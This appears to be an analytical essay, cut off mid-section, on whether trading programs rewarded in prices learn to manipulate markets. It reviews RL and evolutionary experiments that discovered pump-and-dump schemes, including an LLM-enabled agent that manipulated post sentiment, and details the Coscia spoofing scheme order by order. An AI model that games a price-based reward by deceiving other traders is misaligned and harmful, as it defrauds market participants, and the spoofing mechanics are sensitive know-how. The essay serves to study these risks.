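# Algorithmic market manipulation as evidence about AI systems with goals stated in prices

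## How orders make prices, and how trading programs learn

Algorithmic trading is the use of computer programs to decide what to buy and sell, when, and at what price. The people who build such a program usually give it a goal measured in money, such as the profit on a day's trades or the value of a portfolio when the market closes. A price-denominated goal is an objective measured in a market price or in something computed from one. AI systems outside finance can have such goals too, if someone rewards them for a company's share price or for the odds on a betting market.

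A program whose goal is stated in prices can do well by predicting where the price is going and trading ahead of it, or by moving the price itself. It may get the same reward either way, which raises the question of whether it will learn to predict prices or to move them. Manipulation is placing orders or making trades that are profitable because they mislead other traders or push a price away from where it would otherwise have been. This definition is based only on the source of the profit and leaves out intent, which several of the legal tests depend on.

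### The order book

An order book lists the offers to buy and sell at stated prices that are waiting for a match. More than half of the world's financial markets use an electronic order book, according to a count cited in *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book* (Gould and Bonart, 2015). A trader who is willing to wait sends a limit order, which names a price and joins the queue at that price. A trader who wants to trade immediately sends a market order, which takes the best waiting offers on the other side. A trader can cancel a waiting order at any time before it trades.

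*Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025) gives a small example with three price levels on each side of the order book. Quantities are in lots, where one lot is one unit of the asset.

| Price | Lots waiting to buy | Lots waiting to sell |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | | 6 |
| 102 | | 5 |
| 101 | | 2 |
| 100 | 3 | |
| 99 | 4 | |
| 98 | 6 | |

The best offer to buy is at 100 and the best offer to sell is at 101. The mid-price, halfway between them, is 100.5, and traders commonly treat it as the price. If a buyer sends a market order for two lots, it uses up the offers at 101. The next-cheapest offer is at 102, so the mid-price rises to 101. A market order for seven lots would use up the offers at both 101 and 102, raise the mid-price to 101.5 and cost the buyer an average of 101.71 a lot. An order for one lot would leave the mid-price unchanged.

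A large order can also move the price just by waiting. Suppose someone adds 60 lots to the sellers' queue at 101. The mid-price is still 100.5, but the book now looks very different. A common measure of the difference is the queue imbalance,

$$I = \frac{V^b - V^a}{V^b + V^a},$$

where $V^b$ is the quantity waiting at the best price to buy and $V^a$ the quantity waiting at the best price to sell. It runs from −1 (all sellers) to 1 (all buyers). The 60 lots take it from 0.2 to about −0.91. Traders who read the book as a sign of supply and demand will now expect a fall, and some of them will sell.

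The imbalance does help predict the next price move. Gould and Bonart fitted the relation between the imbalance and the next move of the mid-price for ten Nasdaq stocks over 2014. When the imbalance was close to 1, the probability that the next move was upward was about 0.8 to 0.9 for stocks trading below 50 dollars, and about 0.6 to 0.7 for stocks above 100 dollars. Market orders to buy also arrive faster when the imbalance is high. *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas, 2024) reports that, for Apple shares in April 2023, they arrived at a rate of 0.525 a second when the imbalance was above one third, and 0.060 a second when it was below minus one third.

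These are correlations, and a book may be buy-heavy because real buyers are on their way. Simulation can isolate the effect of the order itself. Cheridito and Weiss placed a 60-lot sell order at the best selling price in an artificial market and averaged the results of 10,000 runs. The order pushed the mid-price down much further when the market contained traders who respond to imbalance than when everyone traded at random. The order was very large, though, equal to about 60% of the volume normally traded during the 150-second run.

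Measurements from real exchanges show a similar pattern, with smaller effects. The survey *Limit Order Books* (2010) reports that a market order had about four times the impact of a limit order of the same size. Limit orders one or two price steps behind the best price had only about 20% less effect than those at the best price, although they were less likely to trade. But Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, found that models that ignore an order's distance from the best price describe trading on the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase badly.

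### Price impact

Price impact is the change in price caused by one's own trades. To most traders it is a cost, since it makes the second purchase dearer than the first. Temporary impact affects only the trade at hand. The buyer of seven lots paid more than 101 on average because the cheap offers ran out, and if sellers refill those queues the next buyer pays nothing for it. Permanent impact stays in later prices, for instance because sellers take the purchase as news and put their new offers higher. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, write the two effects as

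$$S_t = S_{t-1} + f(v_t) + \text{noise}, \qquad \tilde{S}_t = S_{t-1} + \kappa v_t .$$

Here $v_t$ is the quantity bought in step $t$ (negative for a sale), $S_t$ is the market price and $\tilde{S}_t$ is the price the trader gets. The function $f$ gives the permanent impact and the constant $\kappa$ the temporary one. The shape of $f$ and the size of $\kappa$ determine whether anyone can profit by pushing the price up and then selling.

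The clean split between temporary and permanent impact is a modelling convenience. Bouchaud (2009), in *Price Impact*, points out that purchases tend to follow purchases for days, because large investors break their orders into pieces. If every piece moved the price permanently, prices would trend predictably, and they mostly do not. So the impact of a single trade must fade. The review *Market Impact* (2022) adds that researchers do not even agree on a formal definition of permanent impact. This matters for the simulations in later sections, where the designer's choice of impact formula determines in advance how much a trader can gain by pushing the price.

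Bouchaud lists three explanations for why trades and price changes go together. Traders may have foreseen the price change, in which case their orders had no effect on it. Other people may suspect that a buyer knows something and adjust their own offers. Or the effect may be purely mechanical, as when the two lots at 101 ran out. Prediction and influence can therefore both appear in the data as a purchase followed by a rise. On an anonymous exchange, nobody can tell an informed purchase from an uninformed one, so Bouchaud concludes that both must have the same impact on average. A manipulator can exploit this by using uninformed trades to move the price.

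Much work on trading avoids these complications by assuming that the trader is too small to move the price. How small is that? Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, examined every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. For large orders that traders split into pieces, they found

$$\frac{\text{impact}}{\text{daily volatility}} \approx c\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{order size}}{\text{daily volume}}},$$

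with $c$ averaging about 0.84 across stocks. By this formula an order for 1% of a day's volume moves the price by about 8% of a typical day's movement. An order a quarter of that size still has half the effect. The assumption is harmless for someone buying a few shares, and poor for a fund that trades a noticeable part of the day's volume.

### How a program learns from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. At each step the program observes a state, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026) describes a program trained this way as a market maker, a trader who continually offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices. The program's state includes the best prices, the queues behind them,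 recent order flow, its own holdings, and the place of its own orders in each queue. Its action is to divide a fixed number of lots among market orders, limit orders at several prices, and lots to hold back.

The program's reward is the cash from its trades, plus the change in the value of its holdings at the mid-price, minus a penalty for holding too much. Over a whole session, the changes in value add up to the value of the remaining holdings at the final mid-price, so the total reward is the cash plus that value, minus the penalties. Cheridito and Weiss set out to build a competent market maker, and their formula has no term that rewards or penalizes manipulation, so a rise in the mid-price adds the same amount whether the program predicted it or caused it.

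Q-learning is a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps an estimate of future reward, written $Q(s,a)$, for every pair of state $s$ and action $a$. After each step the program corrects one entry in this table. In a form equivalent to the code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the rule is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right].$$

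The program receives reward $r$ and moves to state $s'$. The bracket adds that reward to the value of the best action $a'$ available in $s'$, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

The second term in the bracket matters most for manipulation because it credits an action with the value of the situation it leads to. Take a program that places a large buy order and leaves it waiting. No cash changes hands, so $r = 0$. Suppose the book is now buy-heavy, and the program has learned that selling into a buy-heavy book is worth 2. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimate for placing the order rises from 0 to 0.18. After twenty such experiences, with the rest of the table unchanged, it is about 1.58. Placing the order now has a high estimated value, even though the order earned nothing by itself.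 The program can learn this without any concept of deceiving anyone.

The program does have to try the order first. Q-learning programs usually explore by taking a random action with a small probability, 0.1 by default in the code of *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and otherwise take the action with the highest estimate. A table of estimates only works for a modest number of states, so designers replace it with neural networks for anything like a full order book. Tsaknaki and colleagues, for instance, use one network to propose the size of each trade and a second to estimate what that trade is worth in the long run.

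### Recorded prices and markets that react

None of this can teach a program to move prices if its actions never do so during training, and often they don't. *Reinforcement Learning in Queue-Reactive Models* (2025) says the first use of reinforcement learning to carry out large trades was a Q-learning program trained on historical data. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* (Ma and Huang, 2025) describes training on past data, where the program's own trades have no effect, as still typical. The program then goes into a live market, where its trades do affect prices.

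Some simulators built on recorded data account for part of an order's effect on prices. A large order can use up the recorded offers and so get a worse price, which Cheridito and Weiss call direct impact. They call the response of other traders indirect impact. Recorded data cannot include this response because the recorded traders acted before the simulated order was placed.

Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, compared the two settings. They first replayed an hour of real orders and inserted market orders for twice the quantity available at the best price. The mid-price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path, because the recorded orders could not react to the inserted ones. They then built a market of 100 simple trading programs and ran each session twice with the same random numbers, once with a large order and once without. With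 the large order, the mid-price settled at a new level, because the order had changed what the other programs held and therefore what they offered next.

A program trained only on recorded market data can learn to predict prices, but it can't discover that moving them is profitable. It can discover this if it trains in a simulator that reacts to its orders or keeps learning in a live market. Designers can also train on recorded data and add an assumption about price impact, but the effect depends on the assumption. Ma and Huang train on past data while assuming that the market shifts in the worst way within set limits. Their program accounts for impact only as a risk, so it has no reason to seek it out.

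In reacting simulators, the traders may react in ways that real traders would not. Balch and colleagues did not claim to know which of their two settings was more realistic.

### Four grades of evidence

The phrase "an algorithm manipulated the market" can describe very different events, which support different conclusions about what a learning system will do by itself. It helps to sort the evidence by how much of the manipulation method people supplied.

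1. People programmed the method. The software carried out a scheme that its owner had thought of, only faster. This is programmed manipulation.
2. People supplied the manipulative actions and the program learned when to use them. Tsaknaki and colleagues place a 2016 study by Martínez-Miranda and co-workers here: its designers defined honest and manipulative actions beforehand, and the program worked out which paid under various costs and penalties.
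3. The program found the method from profit alone, in a simulation. The program of Tsaknaki and colleagues belongs here. Its reward did not mention manipulation and it did not know the impact formula, yet it learned a profitable way of pushing the price. The simulated market did contain an opportunity of that kind, and the designers had checked that it was there.
4. The same thing happened in a live market, with real traders on the other side.

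Learned manipulation, meaning a method the program arrived at by pursuing a reward that did not mention it, begins at grade 3. The border with grade 2 is not always sharp. In the model by Cartea and colleagues, one of the actions available to the learner is a large order that it must cancel before the next step. The learner worked out for itself to follow that order with a sale, but the designers supplied the order, which is the most suspicious part of the sequence.

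Grade 4 is the hardest to establish. An investigator would need to know what the program traded, what its reward was, and how it was trained. Even then, as Balch and colleagues observe, nobody can rerun a real market without a given order to see how the price would have moved.

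## Profiting from one's own effect on the price

A simple way to profit from moving a price is to buy an asset until its price has risen and then sell it. In a pump-and-dump scheme, the manipulator also spreads false good news, so that other people's purchases cause much of the rise. A large trader might not need the false news, since its own purchases raise the price, but its sales then lower the price again. Whether the trader profits depends on how far small and large trades move the price, how long the effect lasts, and how other traders respond.

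### Round trips that should not pay

The standard definition of price manipulation, from Huberman and Stanzl's *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (2004), is a round trip with a positive expected profit after trading costs. A round trip is a series of trades that starts and ends with no holding. The definition assumes a trader who has no opinion about where the price is heading and knows only how trades move it, so the profit can only come from the trader's own effect on the price. It leaves out people who gain on something they already hold, because they never need to complete the round trip.

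Huberman and Stanzl also define quasi-arbitrage, a sequence of round trips whose expected profit grows without limit and faster than its risk. If one existed, traders would want to trade unlimited amounts and the market could not function. If price impact works the same way at all times, ruling out quasi-arbitrage requires the permanent part of the impact to be linear, meaning that a trade twice as large permanently moves the price exactly twice as far. The temporary part can take other forms.

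The argument is that every departure from linearity allows a profitable round trip. If small trades move the price more per share than large ones, a trader can buy in small pieces and sell in large ones. If large trades move it more per share, the trader does the reverse. If purchases move the price more than equally large sales, buying and then selling the same amounts leaves the price higher, and repeating this enough times is profitable. Some empirical studies find that large purchases have more impact than large sales, but Huberman and Stanzl suggest that these measurements may miss changes in impact over time.

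Changes in price impact over time can create an opportunity to profit even when impact is linear. In one example, the price starts at 10. Each unit traded moves it by 1 in the first two periods and has no effect in the third. A trader who buys three units at 13 and three more at 16 can then sell all six at 16, because selling no longer lowers the price, for a profit of 9.

### Linear impact

The model of Tsaknaki and colleagues shows the arithmetic. A trade of $v_t$ units moves the market price by $f(v_t)$ for good, and the trader pays the previous market price plus $\kappa v_t$. Over a round trip the starting price cancels out and the noise averages to zero, which leaves an expected profit of

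$$E[X] = -\sum_{j<t} f(v_j)\,v_t \;-\; \kappa \sum_t v_t^2 .$$

The first sum pairs each trade with all the earlier trades that had already moved its price. The second is the temporary cost. Now let permanent impact be linear, $f(v)=\theta v$. The trades add up to zero, so

$$0 = \Big(\sum_t v_t\Big)^2 = \sum_t v_t^2 + 2\sum_{j<t} v_j v_t ,$$

and the sum over pairs must equal $-\tfrac12\sum v_t^2$. Substituting this gives

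$$E[X] = \left(\frac{\theta}{2} - \kappa\right)\sum_t v_t^2 .$$

The order and timing of the trades do not affect the profit. If $\kappa$ is greater than $\theta/2$, every round trip loses money, and if the two are equal, every round trip breaks even. If $\kappa$ is smaller, every round trip makes money, even a single purchase followed by a single sale, because the trader buys at close to the old price and sells at the new one. At $\kappa = \theta/2$, the trader pays a price halfway between the market prices before and after the trade, as happens when an order steadily uses up a queue of offers. Huberman and Stanzl find the same threshold in their more general model, where linear permanent impact rules out manipulation if the immediate effect of a trade on its own price is at least half its permanent effect.

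### Concave impact

Impact is concave if doubling a trade less than doubles its effect. Tsaknaki and colleagues write the impact as $f(v) = \theta\,\mathrm{sign}(v)\,|v|^{\delta}$ with $\delta$ below 1. The table compares linear impact with square-root impact, $\delta = 0.5$, for a trader who buys 0.25 units four times and then sells the whole unit. It omits noise and uses a starting price of 100, $\theta = 1$ and $\kappa = 0.5$.

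| Trade | Linear: price before | Linear: price of the trade | Square root: price before | Square root: price of the trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 0.25 | 100 | 100.125 | 100 | 100.125 |
| Buy 0.25 | 100.25 | 100.375 | 100.5 | 100.625 |
| Buy 0.25 | 100.5 | 100.625 | 101 | 101.125 |
| Buy 0.25 | 100.75 | 100.875 | 101.5 | 101.625 |
| Sell 1 | 101 | 100.5 | 102 | 101.5 |

With linear impact, the trader spends 100.5 and gets 100.5 back. With square-root impact, the trader spends 100.875 and gets 101.5 back, a profit of 0.625, because the four small purchases raise the price by 0.5 each, or 2 altogether, while the single large sale lowers it by only 1. Selling in four pieces and buying back in one earns the same amount.

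Temporary costs limit the size of the scheme because they grow with the square of the trade size. With trades four times as large, the trader only breaks even. But the trader can repeat the scheme any number of times. The first round leaves the price at 101, and a second round starting there earns another 0.625 and leaves the price at 102. Real prices almost certainly don't work this way, because someone would already have bid them up without limit.

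There is good evidence that impact is concave, including the square-root law that Sato and Kanazawa found on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. But that law applies to the total size of an order a trader splits into pieces, while the example applies the square root to each piece separately. If the price depended on the square root of everything bought so far, the four purchases would lift it only to 101, and the round trip would lose about 0.14. So observed concave impact doesn't by itself mean a trader can profit this way.

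### Impact that fades

Real impact also fades, which takes away part of the gain before the trader can sell. Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, starts from the principle that no round trip should have a negative expected cost, and works out which combinations of impact and decay are consistent with it. In the discrete form of the model, the price is

$$S_t = S_0 + \sum_{i<t} f(v_i)\,G(t-i) + \text{noise},$$

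where $G$ is the share of a trade's impact that survives after a given time. Suppose impact grows as $v^{\delta}$ and fades as a power of time, $G(\tau) = \tau^{-\gamma}$. An earlier presentation of the work, Gatheral (2008), *No Arbitrage and Market Impact*, derives the condition

$$\gamma + \delta \ge 1 .$$

If the impact exponent and the decay exponent $\gamma$ sum to less than 1, a trader can profit by buying slowly and selling fast. More concave impact has to fade faster to prevent this. When impact is permanent, $\gamma$ is zero, so any concave impact allows the profit, as Huberman and Stanzl also found. Exponential decay allows it too unless impact is linear. With square-root impact and exponential decay, Gatheral finds a small profit from selling five times as fast as buying.

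Gatheral cites estimates for real markets of about 0.6 for $\delta$ and 0.4 for $\gamma$, which add up to 1. With these values the condition holds, and a trader who buys slowly and sells fast loses money on average, even before paying the bid-ask spread.

Other models of fading impact leave less room for profitable manipulation. In *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026), other traders always trade against whatever price displacement the manipulator has caused. Impact in this model is concave and fades, but no round trip has a negative expected cost, at least when costs are measured in the logarithm of the price.

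### A program that learned to push the price

Tsaknaki and colleagues chose a market in which a trader could certainly profit from its own effect on the price. Impact was permanent and extremely concave, with $\delta = 0.1$, so a 15-unit trade moved the price only about 1.3 times as far as a one-unit trade. In Gatheral's terms, $\gamma + \delta$ was 0.1. The temporary cost $\kappa$ was three times $\theta$, which would have made every round trip unprofitable if impact had been linear.

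Each episode had 21 steps, with purchases or sales of up to 15 units. At each step the program saw its holding, the step number and the market price. It trained for 500 episodes, after which Tsaknaki and colleagues saw no further improvement. At first it mixed purchases and sales, but by the end of training it bought in each of the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last.

They compared it with a rival method that was given the correct price formula but had to estimate $\theta$, $\kappa$ and $\delta$ from 500 or 5,000 simulated large orders, each traded at a constant speed. The rival then computed the best round trip as if these estimates were exact. Two benchmarks used the correct formula and the true parameter values. The first was the best strategy with a single buying size and a single selling size, and the second was the best result of a numerical search over all strategies. With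 the experiment's parameters, the formula for the first benchmark gives purchases of about 0.18 units in each of 18 steps, then sales of about 1.1 units in each of the last three. Its expected profit is about 0.001.

Tsaknaki and colleagues tested the strategies at three levels of volatility, the size $\sigma$ of the random price movement in each step. They derived the highest level, 0.0168, from Microsoft's share price in April 2018. The other two were 0.003 and 0.002. The table gives the average profit per run over 1,000 test runs, in ten-thousandths. The rival's profit is also averaged over 100 repetitions of the whole procedure, each with new estimates.

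| Method | σ = 0.0168 | σ = 0.003 | σ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge, two trade sizes | 32 | 14 | 13 |
| Full knowledge, numerical search | 48 | 25 | 23 |
| Rival with 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Rival with 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Learning program, 500 episodes | 11 | 5 | 5 |

At the realistic volatility, the profits of the learning program and both benchmarks did not differ significantly from zero. At the middle level, only the learning program's profit was clearly positive (p = 0.01). The benchmarks earned more on average, but their profits varied much more, and the profit of the rival with 5,000 orders differed significantly from zero in 5% of repetitions, about what chance would produce. At the lowest level, all three were clearly profitable. The better-informed rival averaged more than twice the program's profit, though the rival's profit differed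 significantly from zero in only 36% of repetitions.

With equal amounts of data, the learning program did far better than the rival at every level of volatility. The rival mainly struggled to estimate the shape of the impact function. At the middle volatility with 500 orders, its average estimate of $\delta$ was 0.79, against a true value of 0.1. Its average loss in that case was about 100 times the profit of the better benchmark, so it must sometimes have traded far too much. The program avoided this problem by learning what worked without first fitting a formula. Its results are less certain than they look, though, because Tsaknaki and colleagues did not average them over 100 rounds of training as they did for the rival.

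### How much the program discovered

The experiment required the program to end with no holding, so it had to later sell whatever it had bought in the first 20 steps. It therefore did not need to discover that the profit in a pump-and-dump comes from selling.

The other feature is the reward. For each step it was

$$r_t = S_t v_t - \kappa v_t^2 ,$$

with $v_t$ positive for a purchase. As written, this credits the program with the price of what it buys, although a purchase costs money. Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that maximizing this reward one step at a time already calls for buying. When they changed the first term to $-S_t v_t$, the program sold during the first 20 steps instead.

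The changed version matches the cash a trader would receive, and selling first and buying back later is an equally profitable manipulation in this market. So the program arrives at a manipulative pattern when its reward is cash. But it could do this without learning that trades move prices, because a program that took the immediate reward at every step would trade in the same direction, and the forced last trade would turn that into a round trip.

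The program only had to learn how much to trade, and it did this well. The spread of its profits is consistent with buying about 0.05 units a step, when it was allowed 15. For equal purchases over 20 steps followed by one sale, the model's formula gives a maximum expected profit of about 0.0005, almost exactly what the program earned. Tsaknaki and colleagues don't report training the same program with linear impact, where no round trip is profitable. That would be a useful control, because it would show whether the program stops trading. Their experiment shows that a program can learn from little data to exploit a weakness in price impact, but it is weaker evidence that the program found the scheme by itself.

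### Other programs that bought first and sold later

An older experiment gave its program less guidance. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, used a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate solutions, keeps the best and recombines them with random changes. Each candidate was a list of 800 actions, each of which was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. The algorithm selected candidates only by their profit. The simulation valued any shares left at the end at a fixed fundamental value, so the program did not have to sell them and could not gain by leaving the price high.

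The program traded against 900 simple traders whose behavior combined a belief that the price would return to its fundamental value, trend following, and noise. After 1,500 generations and 15 million simulated sessions, the best candidate bought heavily at the start. The price kept rising after the program slowed its purchases, because trend following led the other traders to buy after the first rise. The program then sold to them at the higher prices. When Mizuta repeated the search with prices that did not respond to the program's trades, the best candidate simply bought while the price was below the fundamental value.

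That comparison is good evidence that the program's influence on prices, and not just its ability to predict them, produced the pump-and-dump. The market was easy to manipulate, though. Mizuta drew the weight on trend following from a range a hundred times as wide as the range for fundamental value. Every session also used the same random numbers, so the program repeatedly fitted a list of trades to one particular day rather than learning a rule it could apply to a new one. Mizuta also ran the full search only once.

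In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) trained a small neural network that acts on current conditions. It traded for 2,000 simulated days against 20,000 retail traders who follow recent price changes. An evolutionary method selected networks by their portfolio return. The trained network went through about nine cycles, each with roughly 26 days of buying, 38 days of pushing the price up, 130 days of selling and 28 days of waiting. It returned an average of 37.7% over 20 test runs, while buying and holding lost 33.4%.

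Zhou and colleagues retrained the network on its final return alone, without the original bonus for completing cycles, and it still completed 6 to 11 cycles. They had also given it the option of wash trading, which means buying from and selling to oneself, and in their market this raised the price. Removing that effect increased the return slightly, to 39.7%. The sustained cycles depended on the square-root impact, and linear impact eliminated them in a simplified mathematical version of the market. The simulation applies the square root separately to each day's trading, which the measured square-root law doesn't support. Spreading an order over several days therefore increases its total effect on the simulated price, as in the worked example.

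A program can also influence a price through social media posts. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) rewarded a reinforcement learning program for changes in the value of its portfolio. The program chose its trades and set the sentiment of posts that a language model wrote for it. A second trader bought or sold according to the sentiment of the posts it saw. When the program could only trade, it lost money on average in five of nine securities outside its training period. When it also controlled the posts, it learned to increase its profit by manipulating their sentiment. Byrd had given the program control of the posts and a trader that responded to them, but the program learned how to use them on its own.

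By contrast, *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) cannot show whether a program learns to manipulate, although it calls one of its three trading programs a manipulator. All three trained on recorded cryptocurrency prices, so none could learn to move a price. The manipulator traded often because its designers gave it a bonus for changing its position. They also made it weight near-term rewards most heavily.

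### Noise, costs and competitors

Noise makes the strategy hard to learn and risky to use. In Tsaknaki and colleagues' experiment, the learning program's profit at the middle volatility varied from run to run by about 15 times its average. At the realistic volatility, telling an average profit of 0.0005 from luck would take around 30,000 runs. But a big firm that made two round trips a day in each of 1,000 similar stocks would have 30,000 results after 15 trading days.

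Trading costs are a more dependable barrier, because they can make this strategy unprofitable even in a market that fails the theoretical test. The model of Tsaknaki and colleagues has no fees and no gap between the buying and selling price. In the worked example, a charge of 0.3125 on every unit bought or sold would cancel the profit from the square-root market, and scaling the trades up or down would not restore it. In Tsaknaki and colleagues' experiment, a charge of about 0.00016 per unit, or about 1% of a typical one-step price movement at the realistic volatility, would cancel the expected profit of the benchmark with two trade sizes. Gatheral also leaves out trading costs, and notes that the conditions on impact are weaker in practice when costs are significant.

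Competitors who recognize the pattern could remove the manipulator's remaining profit by selling as the price rises, or by buying early and selling before the manipulator does. This would not happen if the competitors were programs that learn to push the price together. None of the experiments that found a pump-and-dump included a competitor who could trade against the manipulator in these ways. The simulated trend followers and retail traders also never changed their rules, however much they lost. Even so, their losses can limit the manipulator's profit. When Zhou and colleagues doubled the length of their simulation to 4,000 days, the average return rose only from 39% to 43%, which they attributed to the retail traders having less left to trade with.

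## Spoofing: showing orders that are meant to be cancelled

Spoofing is placing orders one intends to cancel, so that other traders misread supply or demand. A trader who pushes a price up by buying has to pay for every unit, and selling them lowers the price again. A waiting order can also move the price, but it costs its owner nothing unless someone trades with it. The spoofer profits through a smaller, genuine order on the other side of the book. To buy cheaply, for example, a spoofer places a small order to buy and then large orders to sell. Other traders see the large orders, expect the price to fall, and sell to the spoofer's small buy order. The spoofer then cancels the large orders and does the same in reverse to sell at a higher price.

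### One cycle in six-tenths of a second

Michael Coscia, a New Jersey trader with 25 years' experience, used a computer to spoof futures markets from August to October 2011. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined him for his trades on a London exchange, and its *Final Notice* (2013) describes one cycle in Brent crude oil futures, order by order. Prices are in dollars a barrel, and one lot is one contract.

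| Time (milliseconds) | What Coscia's program did | Price | Lots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Placed the genuine buy order | 115.86 | 17 |
| 23 | Placed a false sell order | 115.89 | 122 |
| 122 | Placed a false sell order | 115.88 | 85 |
| 231 | Placed a false sell order | 115.87 | 54 |
| 232–234 | Bought from other traders | 115.86 | 17 |
| 257–265 | Cancelled the false sell orders | | 261 |
| 294 | Placed the genuine sell order | 115.88 | 17 |
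| 316 | Placed a false buy order | 115.82 | 99 |
| 423 | Placed a false buy order | 115.83 | 88 |
| 550 | Placed a false buy order | 115.86 | 122 |
| 579 | Sold to other traders | 115.88 | 17 |
| 593–609 | Cancelled the false buy orders | | 309 |

At the start, the best offer to buy was at 115.86 and the best offer to sell was at 115.88. The false sell orders came in at successively lower prices, and the third undercut every other seller. Within three milliseconds of that third order, other traders had sold Coscia all 17 lots. No person reacts that fast, so if the third order prompted those sales, the sellers were programs. By the time he cancelled the false sell orders, the best prices had dropped to 115.84 and 115.86. The false buy orders then brought them back up, and the cycle ended with the best prices at 115.87 and 115.90.

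Coscia made two cents a barrel on 17 contracts of 1,000 barrels each, or 340 dollars. Two cents was also the gap between the best buying and selling prices when the cycle began. An honest market maker who bought at 115.86 and sold at 115.88 would have earned the same amount, but would have had to wait for both orders to fill and risked the price moving away in between. The false orders let Coscia buy and sell quickly. The *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2013) from CME Group, which owns the main Chicago futures exchanges, likewise found that the strategy let his firm consistently buy at the best buying price and sell at the best selling price. The FCA saw no significant impact on the prices of the London contracts.

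The false orders could dominate the book because they were so large. The average displayed order in Brent futures was for two lots. In the example, according to a chart in the FCA's *Appendix 1B*, Coscia's false orders made up 64% to 89% of everything on their side of the book within five price steps of the best price.

### What the programmer built

Coscia did not write the software himself. In the appeal ruling on his criminal case, Judge Ripple (2017), in *USA v. Michael Coscia*, recounts the testimony of Jeremiah Park, the programmer he hired. Coscia asked for programs that would act "like a decoy" and pump the market, which Park took to mean getting a reaction from other algorithms. The programs waited for suitable conditions, such as a steady price and a wide enough gap between the best offers. They cancelled the large orders in any of three cases:

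- a set time had passed, usually a fraction of a second;
- someone had traded with part of a large order;
- the small order had filled completely.

The second rule limited the main risk of spoofing, which is that someone accepts the false offer and leaves the spoofer with a large unwanted holding. The programs had no equivalent rule for small orders. If a small order filled only in part, the large orders stayed in place to attract traders who would fill the rest.

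The results fit the design. On the Chicago exchanges, about 36% of the small orders filled, compared with 0.08% of the large ones. Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-speed traders' large orders. Over ten weeks the programs placed more than 450,000 large orders and made 1.4 million dollars, or about three dollars per large order. In London, Coscia made about 290,000 dollars on two kinds of crude oil futures but lost 9,350 dollars on gas oil.

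Coscia testified that he got the idea from watching his screen, where he noticed that more trades happened when one side of the book was larger than the other. Researchers later measured this relation between queue imbalance and order flow on Nasdaq. Coscia found the pattern himself and paid for software to exploit it, so the case is programmed manipulation, the first of the four grades of evidence.

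Other traders lost money to the scheme. A witness from the trading firm Citadel said the firm had lost 480 dollars in 400 milliseconds. A witness from XTX Markets put its losses in the low hundreds of thousands. At least one large participant stopped trading on the London exchange because of Coscia's orders.

In July 2013 Coscia and his firm settled with the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). They agreed to pay $2.8 million, half as a penalty and half as returned profits, and to stay out of the markets it oversees for a year (CFTC, 2013). Prosecutors then brought the first criminal case under a 2010 law against spoofing. Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could have traded with them while they were on the book. A jury convicted him on all counts in 2015, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The Seventh Circuit upheld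 the conviction in 2017. Coscia later asked for a new trial, arguing among other things that prosecutors had since charged other people with similar spoofing, so he was less of an outlier than the jury had heard. The Seventh Circuit rejected his request in *Coscia v. United States* (2021).

Spoofing doesn't require a program. In September 2020, JPMorgan Chase agreed to pay $920 million to settle US charges that its traders had spoofed the futures markets for precious metals and US government bonds. The traders, including the heads of two trading desks, entered hundreds of thousands of false orders by hand between 2008 and 2016, about as many as Coscia's programs placed in ten weeks.

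### Why other traders respond

Spoofing would fail if everyone ignored waiting orders. People and programs use these orders because they contain real information about what others are willing to pay. Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, studied this dependence in a simulated market, extending a model first published by Wang and Wellman (2017). Some of the simulated traders set prices using only their own estimate of the asset's value and a random profit margin. The others also learned from recent orders which prices were likely to be accepted.

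A learning trader who wants to buy estimates the chance that an offer at price $P$ will succeed as

$$f(P) = \frac{T + A}{T + A + R},$$

where $T$ is the number of remembered buy orders at $P$ or less that traded, $A$ is the number of sell orders at $P$ or less, and $R$ is the number of buy orders at $P$ or more that failed to trade. The first two are evidence that $P$ is high enough, and the third is evidence that it is too low. The trader then picks the price with the highest expected gain, which is $f(P)$ times the difference between the asset's value to the trader and $P$.

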